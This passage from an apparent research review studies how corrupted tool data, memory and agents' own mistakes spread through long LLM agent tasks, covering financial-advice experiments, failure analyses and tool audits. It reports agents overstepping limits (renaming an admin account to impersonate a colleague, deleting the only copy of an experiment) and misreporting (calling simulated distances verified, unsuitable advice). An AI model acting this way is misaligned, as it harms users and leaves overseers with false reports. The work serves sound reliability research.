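NDCG = DCG / (the highest possible DCG)

Here rel(k) is the relevance grade of the item in position k, and the result ranges from 0 to 1. In this experiment, the grades came from expert rankings and were the same for every user, regardless of risk tolerance.

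Suppose three safe shares and three risky ones all have a grade of 2. Either group gives a DCG of 2/1 + 2/1.58 + 2/2, or about 4.26, so replacing every safe share with a risky one would not change the score.

In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.744 with clean data and 0.723 with corrupted data. Across the seven models, the average ratio of corrupted to clean scores ranged from 0.99 to 1.25, so some agents scored better with corrupted data.

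Wu and colleagues then made the score account for suitability by setting the grade of any share above the user's risk limit to zero. On this version, the corruption was easy to see, as Claude fell from 0.467 to 0.290 and the seven models kept only 51% to 74% of their clean scores.

### Unsuitable advice was common with clean data too

With corrupted data, the agents recommended at least one unsuitable share in 65% to 93% of turns, depending on the model. The range was already 46% to 78% with clean data. Claude had the highest rate in both conditions, at 78.3% with clean data and 92.6% with corrupted data.

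The clean rate is high partly because a single risky share makes the whole turn unsuitable. Only four of the ten companies fall within the limit for users with low risk tolerance, and six within the limit for those with moderate tolerance. Because the users were split evenly between the two groups, choosing three companies at random would give an unsuitable list about 90% of the time.

Some users also chose shares riskier than their stated tolerance allowed, and an agent that followed those choices would break the limit even without false data. A measure of how far the riskiest share exceeded the limit rose in every model, by 0.13 to 0.48 points per turn. The false data made the advice worse, but most of the turns with unsuitable advice would have occurred without it.

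### Two paths into later advice

The financial agent began each turn with a new context that held the user's message and a short memory record. Unlike Codex, it did not carry old tool results forward.

The memory had four fields: the user's risk tolerance, goals, constraints and recent decisions. The agent could update the first three after each turn. The harness filled the fourth with the shares the agent had just recommended.

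Corrupted data could therefore affect advice directly, through the current turn's tool results, or indirectly, through memory that earlier corrupted turns had changed. To separate these paths, Wu and colleagues ran two more versions of the conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One used corrupted tool results but loaded the memory from the clean session at every turn. The other used clean tool results with the memory from the corrupted session.

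| Market data | Memory | Turns with an unsuitable share | Drift from the clean session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean session's | 78.3% | 0 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted session's | 92.6% | 0.384 |
| Corrupted | Clean session's | 94.8% | 0.314 |
| Clean | Corrupted session's | 83.0% | 0.186 |

Drift measures how much a recommended list differs from the list in the same turn of the clean session. Differences in order make up 70% of the score, and differences in which shares appear make up 30%. Identical lists have a drift of 0.

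The current tool results clearly mattered most for unsuitable advice. Corrupting them alone raised the rate of unsuitable advice 16.5 points above its clean level, slightly more than the 14.3 points from full corruption. Corrupting memory alone raised it by 4.7 points, or about 11 of 230 turns.

Wu and colleagues conclude that both paths contribute to drift, since corrupted memory alone produced 49% as much as the full corruption. But when they ran the clean conversations twice with Claude, the two sessions differed by 0.174 on average, barely less than the 0.186 from corrupted memory. Memory may have had some effect, but most of that 0.186 could be ordinary variation between runs.

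*Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the paper, states that corrupting only the current turn produces 95% of the violations. That figure also gives too little weight to how often violations occur without any corruption. Calculated the same way, corrupted memory alone produces 90% of the violations in the table, and clean data with clean memory produce 85%.

### How a false risk score changed the stored profile

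One user's conversation shows how the memory path can work. The user started with low risk tolerance in both sessions, and the agent was again Claude Sonnet 4.6.

1. In turn 1, the corrupted data led the agent to recommend Amazon, Simon Property Group and 3M, among others. The stored risk tolerance stayed low, but the memory now listed these shares as recent decisions.
2. In turn 3, the user settled on the drug company Merck. In the corrupted session, the agent took the recent decisions as a sign that the user was accepting more risk, and changed the stored tolerance to moderate. In the clean session, it stayed low.
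3. In turn 12, the user chose Tesla and mentioned feeling more aggressive. The agent raised the tolerance by one level in both sessions, from low to moderate in the clean one and from moderate to high in the corrupted one.
4. The corrupted session stayed one level higher until the conversation ended at turn 23.

The "recent decisions" that misled the agent were partly its own recommendations, and the user had never chosen Amazon. The memory stored only a conclusion based on the false risk score, not the score itself, much as the 42-dollar refund remained after the wrong price was gone. Someone who inspected the stored profile would find a believable statement about the user and nothing that pointed to the market tool.

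The stored tolerance also affected the next tool result. The market tool sorted companies by how closely their risk matched that tolerance, so even a correct result would list riskier companies first. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, on other tasks, biased stored memories degraded the agent's later tool calls more than neutral memories did in every model tested. Those memories described users and did not come from faulty tools, so the experiment supports only the claim that stored memories affect later actions.

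A model that resisted the corrupted data at first could still end up with errors in its memory. For another user, GPT-5.2 kept three of the four shares from its clean list in the first corrupted turn, the best result of any model. By turn 10, it had changed the user's goal in its memory from steady income to growth and wealth accumulation, and the user's risk tolerance from low to high. Both changes remained at turn 20. Gemma 3 12B had raised the same user's risk tolerance to moderate by turn 10 but returned it to low by turn 20.

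### Corruption on every turn

Wu and colleagues corrupted the data on every turn of their main experiment, so it shows that bad advice persists while the error keeps recurring, but not how far one wrong value spreads. They report that the agents never corrected themselves over 23 turns, but the agents also never received clean market data that could have prompted a correction.

A smaller test with Claude addresses the question more directly by corrupting only some of the turns. The last column of the table shows the rate calculated by assuming that a corrupted turn affects only the advice given in that turn.

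| Share of turns corrupted | Turns with an unsuitable share | Expected with no carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| 25% | 82.2% | 81.9% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 85.5% |
| 75% | 90.4% | 89.0% |
| 100% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

When a quarter of the turns were corrupted, the rate was almost exactly what isolated errors would produce. When half were corrupted, it was about 5 points higher than isolated errors would produce. That difference could come from errors carried over through memory or from chance, since each rate is based on 230 turns from the same ten users.

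The stored memories differed from the clean session's by 12% to 13% when a quarter, half or three quarters of the turns were corrupted, and by 17% when all were. Some of the difference from the clean session could again be ordinary variation. Wu and colleagues take the similar results at the three partial levels as a sign that clean turns rarely repair a corrupted memory. Corrupting a single turn and comparing the memories on every turn after it would test this more directly.

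### No agent questioned the data

Wu and colleagues searched the agents' reasoning in 1,563 corrupted turns for phrases such as "suspicious" and "data seems off". They found no case of an agent questioning whether the tool data were reliable. Claude came closest, remarking in about 5 of its 230 turns that the risk scale seemed upside down, but it then relied on the false price statistics.

The later version covers eight models and 1,840 turns, and its abstract has two versions. One describes Claude's remarks as rare detections that did not change the recommendations, while the other says that no model pushed back in any turn. They seem to differ on whether a passing remark counts as questioning the data.

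An agent can also resist false data without saying so. GPT-5.2 left Tesla and Amazon off its first list for the user who wanted steady income, even though both were shown as low risk, because it judged them too volatile or risky for a cautious investor. A search for expressions of doubt would miss this resistance.

The agents had little reason to doubt the data. They had been instructed to base recommendations on the tools, and the false scores, price statistics and headlines were consistent with one another. None of the tool results would have been counterevidence as He and colleagues use the term. The agents had only their general knowledge to check the data against, for instance that Tesla is a volatile share.

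*Sell Me This Stock* also tested a check that compares the market data with the model's own knowledge. On a leading model, the check flagged the corruption in 99% to 100% of turns, but the overall suitability of the advice did not change.

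## Errors that were not planted: evidence from failed runs and live tools

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose which wrong value to give the agent and when. This let them measure the error's effect, but errors in ordinary use may enter in other ways and spread differently. Researchers have looked for such errors in the trajectories of ordinary runs and in the tools themselves.

### One failed run, from origin to consequence

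Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task by messaging each other. For each run, they recorded the earliest error that led to the final failure, how it spread, what contradicted it, whether it was detected and what it caused.

They demonstrate the record on a run that is not one of the 95. It comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company. The agent had to use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the address of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged in as an administrator, and it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up. After some failed guesses at the address, it wrote to a different colleague, Mike Chen, greeted him as Alex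 and asked for the address. It then reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex, until the run ended after 22 minutes.

| Part of the record | In this run |
|---|---|
| Origin | The agent decides to rename an account instead of searching the directory |
| Spread | It writes to the wrong person, believes that it has asked Alex, and waits |
| Evidence against the error | The directory lists two Alex Turners, and the chat shows Mike Chen's name |
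| Detection and response | None |
| Consequence | Nothing copied, no server, and an account with a false name |

No tool misled the agent here, but the agent's own mistake put a false entry in the company directory. The next agent to look up Alex Turner would find two entries and get no warning that one was false.

### Most of the errors were the agents' own

Wang and colleagues sorted the 95 errors by how they began.

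| How the error began | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent had adequate information and chose wrongly | 40 |
| An agent made up a fact, a result or a check | 25 |
| An agent misread or dropped a correct observation | 10 |
| A message between agents garbled or lost something | 8 |
| A tool's interface was at fault | 7 |
| The task description was defective | 4 |
| An external system was at fault | 1 |

The agents made 75 of these errors (79%). The study has no category for a wrong observation. The closest match is the 8 runs (8%) with a fault in a tool or external system, and some of those faults may have been explicit failures rather than wrong results. In the other 12 runs, the error came from a message or a task description. An agent that receives a garbled question from its manager is in much the same position as one given a wrong tool result.

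The categories also overlap. Some agents passed a tool a placeholder, such as a path named "path_to_local_copy", and the tool reported success. The agent made the first mistake, but the tool's reply then made the placeholder look valid.

Coding agents show a similar split. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs, 1,184 of them failed, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In 57.9% of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. In 32.8% it lacked the knowledge or ability, and in 8.8% something in the environment blocked it.

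Both studies could undercount silent errors because the annotators worked from the trajectory, and a plausible wrong value looks correct to them too if nothing contradicts it. Most of these agents also worked in test environments, where tools may be more reliable than in a company's systems.

### Evidence that agents did not use

In 68 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the trajectory before the run failed. In 32 of these, the evidence appeared before the agent made the mistake.

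Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, though it was in their input, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. In one of those 19, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. 34 runs included some response, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the agent ended up in the same loop. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, which a restored agent would follow again.

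These results resemble those from the customer-service runs, in which agents adopted a wrong value even though their context already contained information that refuted it. But the percentages are not comparable, because He and colleagues set five conditions for counterevidence, while Wang and colleagues counted any observation or message that contradicted the error.

The annotator was also a language model, Claude, and no human checked a sample of its records. One collection, which supplied 88 of the 95 runs, included human labels for the step that decided the failure. The starting point Claude recorded was within one step of that label in 52 runs and more than one step earlier in most of the others.

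Of the 58 runs in that collection by a system called Magentic-One, 26 crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of these, a fault in the harness caused it to print a final answer that no agent had written. About 16 such runs are in Wang and colleagues' sample. The early error in each of these runs may not have caused the failure, and the agents might have corrected it if the run had continued.

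### How long an error stays hidden

In the 88 runs, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through, and the symptom came a median of 5.5 steps later. The longest gap was 126 steps. In the study, the symptom is the step that delivers the failing answer, or the end of the run, so an agent could have seen signs of trouble much earlier.

Zhao and colleagues ran seven models in three harnesses. In each failed run, they marked the decisive error, meaning the one that determined the failure, and separately marked the first visible sign. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and settled the final labels. Half the failed runs had made the decisive error by step 7, could no longer recover by about step 12, and showed a first sign by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

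The median step for the first sign is therefore nine or ten steps after the median step for the error, but the typical gap within a run may be very different. For example, the medians for the error and the point of no return are five steps apart, yet the median gap between them within a run is one step. The median for the first sign also leaves out runs in which no sign appeared.

Wang and colleagues cite this work as showing when the *first* error occurs, but Zhao and colleagues chose the decisive error in hindsight, and it may not be the first.

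In one example, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent continued as if it had worked, writing every page in the wrong folder. At step 23, when it tried to save its work, it got a message that the folder was not a repository.

The command for changing folders prints nothing even when it succeeds, so the empty reply was not a wrong result. The agent mistook it for confirmation. Asking for the name of the current folder would have exposed the mistake at step 3.

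### What a sample of failures leaves out

Wang and colleagues selected only failed runs, so their sample can't include an agent that corrected its error and finished the task. The recovery rate in the sample is zero, whatever the true rate. This selection also skews other figures. If agents that use contradicting evidence usually succeed, the sample leaves out most of them and overrepresents agents that ignored it.

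Take all runs that contain evidence against an error, including successful ones. Let u be the share in which the agent acts on the evidence, r₁ the success rate of those runs, and r₀ the success rate of the rest. Among the failed runs, the ratio of agents that used the evidence to agents that did not is

u(1 − r₁) / [(1 − u)(1 − r₀)]

In the 68 failed runs, this ratio was 7 to 61. If using the evidence makes no difference to success, u is 10%. If using it raises the success rate from 20% to 80%, u is 31%, and if the rate rises from 20% to 95%, u is 65%. The failed runs fit all three cases equally well.

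The finding that no response fully removed an error has the same weakness, since a response that did so would often have saved the run and kept it out of the sample. The 8% share of tool and environment faults also comes from failed runs, so it is too low if agents recover from those faults more easily than from their own bad decisions.

Zhao and colleagues also examined 610 successful runs, and agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of them, or about 433. With 1,184 failures, this means agents recovered in roughly 27% of the runs that contained an error. The figure is approximate because it includes any error in a successful run but only decisive errors in a failed run.

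Among runs that received an error signal, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. The pooled rate is about 56%, so someone who read only the failures would underestimate how often agents react. The comparison is somewhat biased against the failed runs, because in those it counts only responses made before the point of no return, which often came one step after the error.

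Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured recovery directly in 2,518 runs, including successes. After their first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. The 30.5% is close to the 27% from Zhao and colleagues' runs, but about three quarters of the 2,518 runs also come from Terminal-Bench, so the agreement is weaker support than it appears.

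Recovery depended on the feedback agents got. Agents repairing software often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed them. Agents working in a terminal noticed their mistakes more often but stayed stuck. One run counted as solved even though the agent had freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment.

Rahman and colleagues judged the agent's thoughts and actions but did not judge the observations, so their 30.5% recovery rate applies only to the agent's own mistakes and not to wrong tool results.

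### Silent errors in real scientific tools

In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited part of ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases, for faults in the tools themselves. A request passes through a wrapper, a small program that calls the database's API and reshapes the reply for the agent. Information can disappear at either stage.

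A language model compared each database's documentation, website and API to find suspected gaps, and an agent then ran queries that would expose them. Two of the researchers checked the results for 15 databases and confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases, 52 of them in the API and 25 in the wrapper.

| Database | What the agent received | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| EMDB, electron-microscopy data | At most 1,000 search results | The rest of more than 61,000 entries |
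| ClinicalTrials.gov | A success status and an empty list of outcomes | The notice that no results had been posted |
| BV-BRC, microbial genomes | A genome record | Quality scores that the API returns and the wrapper drops |
| ChIP-Atlas, data on gene regulation | The protein name SMAD3 | Whether the record concerned a chemically modified form |

Some failures occurred because the agent misread a correct reply. ChIP-Atlas gives scores as −10 × log₁₀(q), where a smaller q means stronger statistical evidence. A score of 500 therefore means q = 10⁻⁵⁰, but the agent took it for a raw count.

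The queries behind the 91 of 198 cases (46%) targeted suspected faults, and Singh and colleagues warn that the proportions are not representative, so the figure does not estimate how often tool calls go wrong in general. They also say in one place that they chose the 15 databases based on documented candidate faults, and in another that they chose them at random. Their definition covers more than wrong results, since it includes functions that a website offers but the API lacks.

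The audit is more useful for showing what these errors look like. Missing data or fields were the most common problem (38 occurrences), followed by faults in searching, filtering or ranking (20). Most of the injected errors in the earlier experiments replaced a right value with a wrong one. With the audited tools, an agent could receive only correct values and still give a wrong answer, for example if a tool returned 1,000 entries from a longer list and the agent reported 1,000 as the total. Panthi and Abdelfattah's detector caught none of the results that their harness had cut short.

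Such omissions usually persist when the agent repeats the call, so the agent would need another source, such as the website. Singh and colleagues observed that the agent generally reported explicit failures but often did not mention that results might be incomplete. They tested tools one at a time, so they did not measure how far the effects of an omission spread through a longer task.

### Planted and real faults side by side

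*DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark in which agents search for the cause of faults in data pipelines, compares planted faults with real ones. The planted faults were structural, with a mix of explicit and silent symptoms. The real ones were almost entirely mistakes in pipeline logic, with silent symptoms. On a scale from 0 (the same mix of fault types) to 1 (no fault types in common), the distance between the two sets was 1.

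The comparison used only ten real incidents, but the three models ranked in the same order on those as on the planted faults. Planted faults may therefore be good enough for comparing models even when they don't reflect which faults occur in practice. This is less clear for agents that run into a silent error during other work, because the agents in this benchmark already knew they were looking for a fault.
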